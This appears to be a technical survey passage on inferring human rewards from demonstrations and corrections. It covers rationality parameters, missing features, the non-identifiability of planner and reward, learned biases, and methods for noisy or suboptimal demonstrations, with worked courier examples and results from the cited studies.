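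In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward model had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right reward with a high $\beta$ from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance the model had no feature for, the robot assigned a low $\beta$ to every reward and favoured none of them.

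### Learning less from unexplained corrections

People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it works. A standard learner compares the features of its planned trajectory, $\Phi(x_R)$, with those of the trajectory implied by the push, $\Phi(x_D)$, and adjusts its weights in proportion to the difference. Bobu and colleagues multiply this adjustment by $p$, the probability that the known features explain the push:

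$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\, p\,\big(\Phi(x_D) - \Phi(x_R)\big), \qquad p = \frac{\Gamma_1}{\Gamma_1 + \Gamma_0}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. $\Gamma_1$ is the probability that the push is explainable, given the estimated $\beta$, times the likelihood of the new feature values if the push is explainable. $\Gamma_0$ is the same product for an unexplainable push. If $p = 1$, the robot learns as usual, and if $p = 0$, it learns nothing.

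The estimate of $\beta$ depends on how much effort the person seems to have wasted:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u_H\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}.$$

The actual push is $u_H$, and $u^*$ is the smallest push that would have changed the known features in the same way. The push has $k$ dimensions, and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to bring a cup closer to the table, so it gives a high $\hat\beta$. Someone who turns the cup upright may lower it slightly by accident, but a much smaller push could have lowered it as much, so $\hat\beta$ is low. To convert $\hat\beta$ into a probability, the researchers used earlier pushes from 12 other people whom they had told which feature to correct.

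They then compared this method with standard learning in a study with another 12 participants. On two tasks, the robot's feature set included the feature that participants were correcting, and on the other two it was missing. They measured how far the features of the robot's trajectory were from those of the desired one. The new method did significantly better when the feature was missing, and there was no significant difference when it was included.

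Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot significantly higher on completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising because ignoring a correction stops the robot from learning something false but doesn't teach it the missing feature.

### What a low beta can't distinguish

A low $\beta$ can also mean that the demonstrator is careless. In the noise example, couriers who actually tossed a coin would also take the shorter route half the time, so the observer would estimate the same $\beta$. A low $\beta$ is the model's only way to represent behaviour it can't explain. Methods that estimate $\beta$ from noisy data usually interpret a low value as carelessness. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong behavioural model.

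One of their tests produced this kind of false alarm. The robot's model included distance from the table, summed over the whole trajectory, so the best demonstration lowered the cup immediately and kept it low. Most people lowered it gradually, which the robot treated as noise. A single demonstration was often not enough to identify the right reward, but all 12 together were.

Repeated choices in the same situation can help distinguish a missing feature from carelessness. Couriers who care about noise will take the same route 90% of the time, while couriers who choose at random will split evenly. Consistency is therefore evidence against carelessness, but it doesn't prove that a feature is missing, because a systematic bias or a false belief about the routes can also make people consistent.

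A high $\beta$ doesn't prove that the features are complete, either. If the quieter route were always the shorter one, the observer would confidently conclude that couriers like short routes. The same thing happened with the robot arm when people started from a different position, where some of the paths that kept the cup away from their bodies also avoided the laptop. The robot became confident that these people cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for more flexible rewards, since some wrong reward will nearly always fit a few demonstrations. They recommend collecting more varied data.

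### Asking about neglected features

A demonstrator may be careful about some features and careless about others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, therefore give each feature its own rationality parameter:

$$P(x \mid \theta,\beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\Phi_i(x)\Big).$$

In this version, $\theta$ gives the weights of a reward instead of a cost. If a person carries a cup past a laptop at a different distance each time, the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ for the distance feature is close to zero. The person may not care about the laptop ($\theta_i \approx 0$) or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright ($\beta_i \approx 0$). Similar demonstrations cannot show which explanation is right, however many there are.

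Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. It decides whether the variation is large by comparing it with simulations of policies that either pursue or ignore each feature. It then tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In a simulation and a user study with a real robot arm, these targeted requests improved the inferred reward more than random requests or passive data collection did.

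*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of information to choose which preferences to ask people about. Both methods assume the relevant feature is already on a list of candidates, so they can detect neglect of a listed feature but cannot identify an unlisted one.

### Adding a missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks the person for help when $\beta$ is low. The person moves the robot from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to a safe distance away. Each state in this movement should have a higher feature value than every later one, so a movement of 39 states, the average in their tests, provides 741 ordered pairs. A neural network learns the feature from these pairs, and the robot then reinterprets the original correction.

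In three tasks with a robot arm, ten such movements produced a more accurate reward than a neural network learned from ten full demonstrations. The advantage remained when 12 non-experts taught the features in a simulator. However, they all had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. People correcting a robot at home would have to work out which features it was missing.

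Learning rewards directly from states can work better than teaching missing features separately. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) found this in tests with a simulated human and a real robot, where the feature-teaching method received ten feature demonstrations for each missing feature.

A robot that helps people by inferring their intentions can also stop helping when no intention it knows explains what the person is doing. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021), the robot then returns control, watches the person complete the task and adds the new intention to its list.

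Newer methods use language models to suggest features. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) show a language model the person's trajectory and the one the current reward would produce, and ask which feature best explains the difference. The model writes code to calculate that feature, and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assigns it a weight. The process repeats until the two trajectories are similar enough.

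When the researchers moved the goal to a new location, the learned rewards scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on three maze tasks and 0.90 on a task involving a laptop, on a scale from 0 (the worst trajectory) to 1 (the best). But in these simulations, the test for when to stop compared the trajectories using the true features, which a real observer wouldn't know. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could judge the robot's behaviour instead.

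In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the whole reward function as code and improves it through an evolutionary search. People can read the code and may notice if something is missing.

Adding features is also risky, because with only a few demonstrations an irrelevant feature can fit the data by chance. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to identify which parts of the state are irrelevant to an instruction, then trains the reward to ignore them.

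## Learning the demonstrator's biases instead of assuming them

An observer with complete lists of options and features still has to assume a rule that turns a reward into behaviour. Every such rule is partly wrong for people, so researchers have tried to learn the rule from data along with the reward. Demonstrations alone aren't enough to learn both, because an observer who may choose any rule can make any reward fit any behaviour. Researchers have had some success by adding an assumption about how rational people are, or by using tasks whose reward they already knew.

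### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$. The planner is a complete model of the person's behaviour, including every bias, and applying it to the reward function gives the person's policy, $\pi = p(R)$. They assume that the observer already knows the environment and what the person would do in every state, so the observer only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward.

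Their argument starts from the fact that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. If a courier would take the street whatever she wanted, then watching her take it tells us nothing about what she wants. Watching her in other environments can resolve some of the ordinary ambiguity in rewards, but it doesn't help here, because the planner can ignore her reward there too.

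An agent that acts on the wrong split can lose a great deal. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected return of the agent's policy under $R$, and suppose the observer can't tell whether the true reward is $R$ or $-R$. The agent's losses in the two cases add up to the whole gap between the best and worst policies:

$$\underbrace{\max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi') - J_R(\pi)}_{\text{loss if the reward is } R} + \underbrace{J_R(\pi) - \min_{\pi'} J_R(\pi')}_{\text{loss if the reward is } -R} = \max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J_R(\pi').$$

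Whatever the agent does, it therefore loses at least half of this gap under one of the two rewards.

### Why simplicity doesn't choose

An observer can usually overcome impossibility results like this one by preferring simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A program that outputs a pair can output the policy with one more step, applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy.

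But a few extra instructions are enough to turn the policy into any of three absurd pairs:

- The courier wants nothing, and her planner outputs her policy regardless.
- She earns 1 whenever she does what her policy prescribes, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She loses 1 whenever she does what her policy prescribes, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

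These pairs are among the simplest explanations of her behaviour, and they all predict it perfectly, but they would lead an agent to do different things on her behalf. An agent that believed she wanted nothing would have no reason to do anything. One that believed she wanted to follow her policy would copy her, including her mistakes, and one that believed she wanted to go against it would avoid everything she does.

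The true pair also has a negative version, in which the person has the opposite reward and the planner pursues the opposite of any reward it is given. This version is about as simple as the original, since a program that minimises a list of costs can be as short as one that maximises the same numbers as rewards.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that any reasonable split, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is more complex than the absurd ones. It must specify each bias in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about rationality also differ between cultures and can change within one person, so choosing a split requires information that the policy doesn't contain. Finally, people have looked for a simple rule for thousands of years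 without finding one.

This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A complicated pair can still be the shortest way to produce a complicated policy. If people's behaviour comes from a set of wants and a set of biases, the shortest program for it might have that structure, and the absurd pairs would then be slightly longer. A slight difference could matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit, so a difference of ten bits would give odds of about 1,000 to 1.

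The argument might also prove too much. We could split the history of the universe into an empty starting state and a law that lists every event, but that doesn't make simplicity useless in physics. The comparison has limits, since the universe may run on simple laws, while human behaviour may not come from anything that divides neatly into a planner and a reward.

The negative twin is harder to dismiss, because it is about as simple as the true pair whether or not the conjecture holds. Other measures of simplicity don't remove the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that penalising long running times still leaves the courier who wants nothing among the simplest explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three absurd pairs, but not other pairs that split the absurdity between planner and reward. An observer needs some reason other than simplicity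 to believe that people usually pursue what they want.

### Extra assumptions and extra data

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for such beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. Behaviour alone can't establish these assumptions. People often agree about what others want and which of their choices are mistakes, so they must share some of them.

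How many assumptions an algorithm would need to tell biases from preferences is an open question. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic scenario in which people label a few examples of each. Once the algorithm could tell the two apart, it could learn more from psychology papers and novels. Without those labels, it would treat a person's written statement about what they want as just another action to predict.

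In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, a few labels aren't enough because some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. He argues that anchoring, the effect of an irrelevant number on a later judgement, is formally very close to a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias. An algorithm would then make large mistakes as soon as it moved beyond the labelled examples. He presents no experiment to show which scenario is more realistic.

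Another source of data is what people approve of. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin points out that people discount the future more in what they do than in what they say they prefer. If the same preferences underlie both, the difference must come from bias. Comparing actions with approval would reduce the number of labels an algorithm needs, but someone would still have to decide that the preferences are the same, and biases that affect both would remain hidden.

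Knowing how a person reached a decision might also help researchers infer what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with a strong hand, who calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases. If she were a computer program, researchers could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. With a human brain, they would first have to work out which parts represent the cards.

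### A planner learned by a neural network

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a demonstrator's biases can be learned in practice with only a few assumptions. Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. If they know the reward, they can adjust the network until it reproduces the demonstrator's moves. If they already have a planner, they can hold it fixed and adjust the reward instead.

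Both of their methods assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. This doesn't rule out the negative twin, so each method adds a second assumption. In the first, they assume that they know the reward in some of the tasks. They learn the planner from those tasks and use it to infer the reward in the rest. In the second, they assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal. They train the planner, a neural network, on a simulated optimal agent, and then adjust the planner and the rewards together to fit the real demonstrations.

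They compared these methods on random 14-by-14 grids with 12 simulated demonstrators: an optimal one, five biased ones and a noisy version of each. Two of the biased demonstrators were tempted by small nearby rewards. The naive one gave in, while the sophisticated one foresaw the temptation and took a detour. Of the other three, one planned only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident that its moves would work as intended, and one was underconfident. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations, and the method that relies on known rewards was told the reward for 7,000 of them.

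The table shows the true reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. To make the comparison fair, the researchers used the same kind of network even when they assumed a fixed model.

| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Learned from known rewards | Learned from a near-optimal start | Learned without that start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
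| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 2.6 |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 2.6 |
| Overconfident, no noise | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 2.6 |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming either standard model, though not for every demonstrator. Without the near-optimal start, it failed completely. Yet when the researchers moved the walls of the grids, the version without that start predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves with 72% accuracy, compared with 64% for the version with it. The version without the start also earned the same 2.6% with all 12 demonstrators, which suggests that its network had learned to predict moves without using the reward, much like the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. Accurate predictions therefore don't show that an algorithm has found the right reward.

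The networks also planned less accurately than an exact algorithm. With the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the network that learned from known rewards recovered 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. The difference is smaller in their averages, where learning the bias gained 7 to 10 points over the Boltzmann assumption, compared with the loss of 11. The exact planner also averaged only 71.9% over all 12 demonstrators, because it earned less than 9% with two of the noisy ones.

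For four of the five biases without noise, however, the exact planner still earned between 96% and 99%. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works well in such cases because the observer can identify the best square as long as the biased demonstrator eventually reaches it. An agent that goes to that square and stays there earns almost all the available reward, so these grids are a forgiving test of reward inference. The assumption that demonstrators plan the same way across tasks is also stronger for real people, who may use different shortcuts for different tasks.

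### False beliefs learned from known rewards

An observer who knows what someone wants in a few tasks can also learn their false beliefs. In the earlier locked-gate example, 90% of couriers took the street. They could have disliked the courtyard, or believed its gate was locked 44% of the time. Suppose 90% also take the street when they race each other and care only about time. Dislike is then irrelevant, so the belief must explain their choice. If 95% instead take the street on ordinary trips, the courtyard seems worse by 2.94, and the observer can attribute 2.20 of this to the belief and the remaining 0.74 to dislike.

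Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, apply this idea to larger problems. Given tasks $i$ with known rewards $R_i$ and demonstrations $D_i$, they look for the believed dynamics $\hat P$ that maximise

$$\sum_i \sum_{(s,a) \in D_i} \log \pi_{R_i,\hat P}(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_{R_i,\hat P}$ is the maximum causal entropy (MCE) policy of someone who wants $R_i$ and believes $\hat P$. A single task isn't enough, because a person who believed that every action leads straight to the goal might do anything. With several different goals, the same beliefs have to explain how the person pursues each one.

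Reddy and colleagues simulated a user whose direction keys didn't do what the user thought they did. Ordinary MCE inference, which assumes that the user knows the real dynamics, failed to learn the reward. When the researchers first learned the user's beliefs about the dynamics from tasks with known rewards, the same inference produced accurate rewards. Inferring rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method.

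They also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, with nine landing sites as the known tasks. The players crashed often, and their actions made more sense for a slower version of the game. The researchers built an assistant that worked out where a player expected each action to take the spacecraft, then chose the action that would come closest to that result in the actual game. With its help, players made significantly more successful landings and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

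This is good evidence that the learned model was useful, but weaker evidence that it described what players believed. People who react slowly would also seem to be playing a slower game. Reddy and colleagues note that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version to save effort. The test with people measured assistance, not reward inference, so only the simulation shows that learned beliefs can correct an inferred reward.

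### What a known bias reveals

If the observer knows the demonstrator's bias, the bias can make the reward easier to infer. Suppose the observer considers it equally likely that the street is better than the courtyard by 1, 2 or 3. An optimal courier always takes the street, so the observer can't tell from her choices which value is right. A Boltzmann courier with $\beta = 1$ takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, depending on the value, so the observer can work it out from a long enough record.

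*Human irrationality* measures this with mutual information, the amount by which seeing the policy reduces uncertainty about the reward:

$$I(\theta;\pi) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid \pi).$$

Here $H(\theta)$ is the uncertainty about the reward before seeing the policy $\pi$, and $H(\theta \mid \pi)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The paper proves that in some problems optimal behaviour reveals nothing about the reward while Boltzmann behaviour reveals everything. The proof assumes the observer knows the exact policy, so the result is less useful in practice when preferences are strong. A Boltzmann courier crosses the courtyard about 1.2 times in 10,000 trips if the street is better by 9, and about 0.5 times if it is better by 10. Telling these rates apart would take tens of thousands of trips.

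The researchers also simulated eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random decision problems, including optimism, hyperbolic discounting and an illusion of control over chance events. With 30 steps of behaviour and a correct model of the bias, seven of the eight kinds, at their best settings, were more informative than rational behaviour. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, in which people weigh losses and gains differently. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference harder.

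A driving simulation shows where the extra information comes from. A driver wants to merge between two slower cars, and an observer tries to infer which of four possible weights the driver puts on keeping up speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the weight, so the observer learns almost nothing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead merges if the weight is low but tries to overtake by going off the road if it is high, which gives the observer about half of the information needed to identify the weight.

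The benefit disappears if the observer models the bias wrongly. When the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality, inferring the reward from the demonstrations could be worse than ignoring them and keeping the prior. The score was the logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the true reward, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. This helps explain why the results look much worse than those of Shah and colleagues, whose agents only needed a reward good enough to find the best square.

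A roughly correct model often avoided most of this damage. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even an observer who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a short planning horizon and a high discount rate, did better than one who ignored short-sightedness. These results favour learning the strength of a few known biases over learning an unrestricted planner. Shah and colleagues likewise recommend a middle ground between relying on data and relying on known biases.

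However, *Human irrationality* acknowledges that a robot can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one only if it has a precise model of the bias. It suggests training people to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly, so that the robot would know their bias in advance, but leaves tests with real people to future work.

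## Learning rewards from noisy and suboptimal demonstrations

Some errors in demonstrations have little to do with how the demonstrator plans. People slip, some are less skilled, and sensors record things that didn't happen. These errors usually make a preference look weaker than it is, but if a demonstrator repeats the same mistake, the preference can look reversed.

### Four kinds of noise

Suppose a skilled courier chooses between a street and a courtyard, and takes the street, the better route, 95% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, the street's reward is then higher than the courtyard's by $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$. The table shows what an observer infers if the data are flawed.

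| Kind of noise | What goes wrong | Share recorded on the street | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Every courier picks at random on 20% of trips | 86% | 1.82 |
| Mixed skill | One courier in five always picks at random | 86% | 1.82 |
| Corrupted records | One entry in ten names the wrong route | 86% | 1.82 |
| Consistent suboptimality | Every courier takes the courtyard 95% of the time out of habit | 5% | −2.94 |

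The total is 86% both for the random choices (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5) and for the wrong entries (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). An observer who sees only the total can't tell the first three problems apart. More detailed records help. If each courier makes 20 trips, random slips mean that everyone takes the street on about 17 of them, while mixed skill produces one group that takes it on about 19 and another on about 10. A wrong entry may also contradict other data, such as the arrival time.

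In these three cases the observer still infers that the street is better, but underestimates by how much. Larger gaps shrink more than smaller ones. If 20% of choices are random, people take the street at most 90% of the time, so the inferred gap can't exceed 2.20, while a true gap of 1 shrinks only to 0.78. Changing $\beta$ can't undo this, because it rescales all gaps by the same factor. The noise can also change which policy looks better. One mistake that loses 2.94 in reward is worse than two that lose 1.30 each, but under the learned reward the single mistake loses 1.82 and the pair loses 1.98.

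Rankings change more easily when the noise varies between places, as it does at the two junctions described earlier. Slips on 20% of trips would make this junction's gap of 2.94 look smaller than a gap of 2.20 at a junction without slips.

An observer who knew that 20% of the choices were random could subtract them and recover the 95%. But the record fits any share of random choices from 0 to 28% equally well, and the inferred gap rises from 1.82 to infinity over that range. The methods in this section differ mainly in where they get the missing information.

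### Measuring the demonstrator's reliability

Researchers often set $\beta$ to 1 without measuring it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, instead ask people to pursue a reward $r'$ that the researchers already know. With the reward known, they can estimate $\beta$ from the choices $c_i$:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_\beta \sum_i \log \frac{\exp(\beta\, r'(c_i))}{\sum_c \exp(\beta\, r'(c))}.$$

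Ghosal and colleagues tested estimating $\beta$ in gridworlds where the reward depends on the colour of each square. A simulated person gave feedback five times on each of four known rewards, and then five times on an unknown one. The feedback was demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, or decisions about when to stop a robot. When the person was very noisy, the estimated $\beta$ led to significantly better rewards than the default of 1, and nearly the same results as the true $\beta$. They report that estimating $\beta$ also helped with systematically biased demonstrators and in a user study.

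Overestimating $\beta$ did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a courier with $\beta = 0.2$ chooses between two routes whose rewards differ by 1, and takes the worse one on three of five trips, which is not unusual for such a low $\beta$. An observer who knows the size of the difference, but not which route is better, will favour the wrong one. The odds for that route are only about 1.2 to 1 if the observer uses the correct $\beta$, but about 148 to 1 if the observer assumes $\beta = 5$. Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong $\beta$ leaves the ranking intact if data are unlimited, but with only five trips it can make an observer very confident in a conclusion based on chance.

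This may also explain part of the damage in *Human irrationality*, where the observer assumed $\beta = 10$.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend choosing a low $\beta$ when in doubt. They argue, in part, that if the demonstrator is optimal, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever $\beta$ the observer assumes. The proof omits the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim is false in general. Suppose the street's reward is 1 higher than the alternative's, and a courier always takes the street. A reward difference of 3 then fits her choices better than the true difference of 1. A weaker, true claim still supports the advice. With $n$ options, the true reward always gives the best choice a probability of at least $1/n$, but the probability it gives to a mistake falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises.

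A single $\beta$ is still a crude summary of the noise. If 20% of the couriers' choices are random, calibrating on a known gap of 2.94 gives a $\beta$ of 0.62. The observer will estimate other gaps of 2.94 correctly, but will estimate a gap of 1 as 1.26. Calibration also assumes that people pursue an assigned goal as carefully as their own.

The right kind of feedback to collect also depends on $\beta$. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when $\beta$ was low, and less informative when it was high, even if people were equally reliable at both.

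### Giving suspicious data less weight

An observer can also model the random choices separately:

$$P(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi_R(a \mid s) + \frac{\eta}{n},$$

where $\pi_R$ is the Boltzmann policy, $\eta$ is the share of random choices and $n$ is the number of actions. In the courier example, with $\eta = 0.2$, a trip through the courtyard has a 71% chance of being a random choice, because random choices account for 10 of the 14 courtyard trips in every 100. A trip down the street has only a 12% chance. An algorithm can calculate these chances from its current estimate of the reward, give likely random choices less weight, estimate the reward again and repeat. In the example, the weighted data converge on the original 95%.

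This approach assumes that the errors are random and not too common. Zheng and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to sparse noise of this kind in 2014. The observer also needs to estimate $\eta$, and can do so from easy choices, which an attentive demonstrator almost never gets wrong. If 10% of couriers take an obviously terrible route, about 20% of their choices are probably random.

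When demonstrators differ in skill, it makes more sense to weight whole demonstrations or demonstrators. Wu et al. (2019) and Tangkaratt et al. (2020) developed imitation methods that score each piece of training data by how good it seems. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025) point out in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models* that such methods usually need some data that people have already scored, which can be hard to get. Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning (Zhang et al., 2021) learns the scores and the policy together.

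Another imitation method, Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations (BCND), gives more weight to actions that were more probable under its own earlier policies. It therefore shifts towards what most demonstrators do, which helps if the majority is right.

These results are about imitation and may not carry over to inferring rewards. The couriers take the street 86% of the time, and an imitator that always takes it improves on them because the street is better. But an observer who infers a reward from data with the slips removed can't tell how much better the street is, because the slips were the only evidence of that. If most couriers take the courtyard out of habit, removing the less common choice discards the few trips that could have revealed the mistake.

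### Repairing corrupted records

Chen and colleagues try to restore corrupted data instead of ignoring them. Their method assumes that sensor errors affect states and actions independently, so that a correct action can help to reconstruct a wrong state, and the reverse. It works in three stages:

1. Compress each state and action with a neural network, and flag those that look unusual compared with their neighbours. The method always trusts the more typical half of the states and the more typical half of the actions.
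2. Train diffusion models, which learn to remove noise step by step, on the pairs in which the method trusts both the state and the action.
3. Use these models to correct the state or the action when only one of them looks wrong. If both look wrong, discard the pair.

In the main tests, which used simulated robots, the researchers added noise to 20% of the states and 20% of the actions, or 40% of each for a robot hand. A robot trained by ordinary imitation of the noisy data picked up an object in 44% of attempts, compared with 91% after the repair. The repair also raised the success rate from 68% to 80% for pushing an object and from 46% to 52% for rotating a block with the hand.

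The repair depends on the errors being recognisable and the dataset being mostly clean. When the noise was uniform, so that corrupted points didn't stand out from their neighbours, the repaired data gave a 72% success rate, no better than the 75% from the noisy data. Lowering the share of data to trust from 50% to 40% reduced the success rate from 91% to 33%.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't correct demonstrations that are suboptimal but accurately recorded. They also didn't infer a reward from the repaired data. Anyone doing so would have to check that the repair hadn't replaced genuine but unusual choices with typical ones.

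A learner can take a sensor's error rate into account if it is known. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) do this in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* for reward machines, which give rewards for completing events in the right order, such as fetching coffee and then taking it to an office. Their agent calculates the probability that each event happened, given what the sensor reported, and prefers reward machines that explain the more certain records. They report that it performed about as well as agents with handwritten reward machines. However, the agent learns from its own attempts and finds out whether each one reached the goal, which an observer of demonstrations often can't find out.

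### Using rankings to do better than the demonstrator

The methods so far try to recover what good demonstrators would do. If all the demonstrations are poor, an observer needs to know in which direction better behaviour lies. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, get this information from rankings. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network $r$ to give better trajectories a higher total. The probability it gives to trajectory $A$ ranking above trajectory $B$ is

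$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_{s \in A} r(s)\big)}{\exp\big(\sum_{s \in A} r(s)\big) + \exp\big(\sum_{s \in B} r(s)\big)}.$$

Suppose three couriers arrive 30, 20 and 10 minutes late. An ordinary IRL algorithm searches for a reward under which all three are nearly optimal. An algorithm that is also given a ranking favouring the shorter delays can infer that lateness is bad. An agent trained on the resulting reward will try to arrive on time, even though none of the couriers did.

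Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on Atari games and simulated robots, where it often achieved more than twice the score of the best demonstration. They also found that it tolerated errors in the rankings and could learn by watching another agent gradually improve, with no ranking except the order in time. These results are evidence about the learned reward, since the agent can only beat the demonstrations by following it, but a high score doesn't prove that the reward is right everywhere.

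A ranking also doesn't show where a trend ends. If couriers who ride at 10, 15 and 20 km/h are ranked in that order from worst to best, the simplest reward that fits this ranking increases with speed, and an agent might treat 60 km/h as better still. The data contain no evidence against this, because no courier rode fast enough to cause problems. Bayesian REX, covered in the next section, measures some of this uncertainty.

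D-REX, a 2020 method by Brown, Goo and Niekum, produces the rankings automatically. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, adds different amounts of random noise to its actions, and ranks the trajectories with less noise higher. If the policy takes the better of two routes 95% of the time, replacing 20% of its choices with random ones lowers this to 86%, and replacing half lowers it to 72.5%, so the ranking is correct.

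The automatic ranking assumes that noise makes behaviour worse. But noise improves the choices of couriers who take the worse route 95% of the time out of habit. Replacing 20% of their choices with random ones raises the share of good choices from 5% to 14%, so the ranking is backwards. If a demonstrator is good overall but consistently wrong at one junction, noise will still make the whole trajectory worse, so the ranking of trajectories can be right while the reward at that junction is wrong. Human rankings could correct this if the judges noticed the mistake.

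*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) criticises D-REX for another reason, finding that its learned rewards become unreliable when the agent meets unfamiliar states. D-REX learns these rewards from the trajectories of a copied policy, which can drift into situations that the demonstrations don't cover. The paper's alternative, SSRR, first learns a reward and policy through IRL. It then estimates how performance falls as noise increases, and trains a new reward to match this curve instead of using only the order of the trajectories. *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023) still described SSRR as the state of the art for continuous control.

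SSRR also relies on added noise, which has two weaknesses according to *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021). The damage depends on where the noise falls, since a random swerve matters more at a busy junction than on an empty road. Random noise may also fail to produce the full range of bad behaviour. The paper's method instead makes trajectories worse systematically, and its rewards matched the true reward at least as well as those of a leading existing method.

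An agent can also outperform its demonstrator without learning what the demonstrator wanted. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, combine imitation with a bonus for exploring transitions that differ from the demonstrations. Their agents exceeded expert scores on Atari games and simulated robot tasks, but this doesn't show that the agents inferred the experts' rewards, because a preference for novelty suits many games. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such bonuses may lead an agent to pursue an objective that the demonstrations don't imply.

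### When most demonstrations are noisy

In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how many bad demonstrations their reward-learning method, FLORA, can tolerate. FLORA tracks how objects move in a video and uses a language model to write a program that measures progress on a task. A separate optimiser tunes the numbers in the program. The best programs identify the stages of the task correctly and give scores that rise as the demonstration proceeds. FLORA uses five demonstrations, three to tune the program and two to check that it generalises.

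The test used a simulated robot that pulls a lever. The researchers made some demonstrations worse by adding noise to the robot's actions, then checked whether the learned reward ranked successful, partly successful and random attempts in the same order as the simulator's own reward. They measured this agreement as a correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Noisy demonstrations | Original positions | Positions shifted by 40 cm |
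|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

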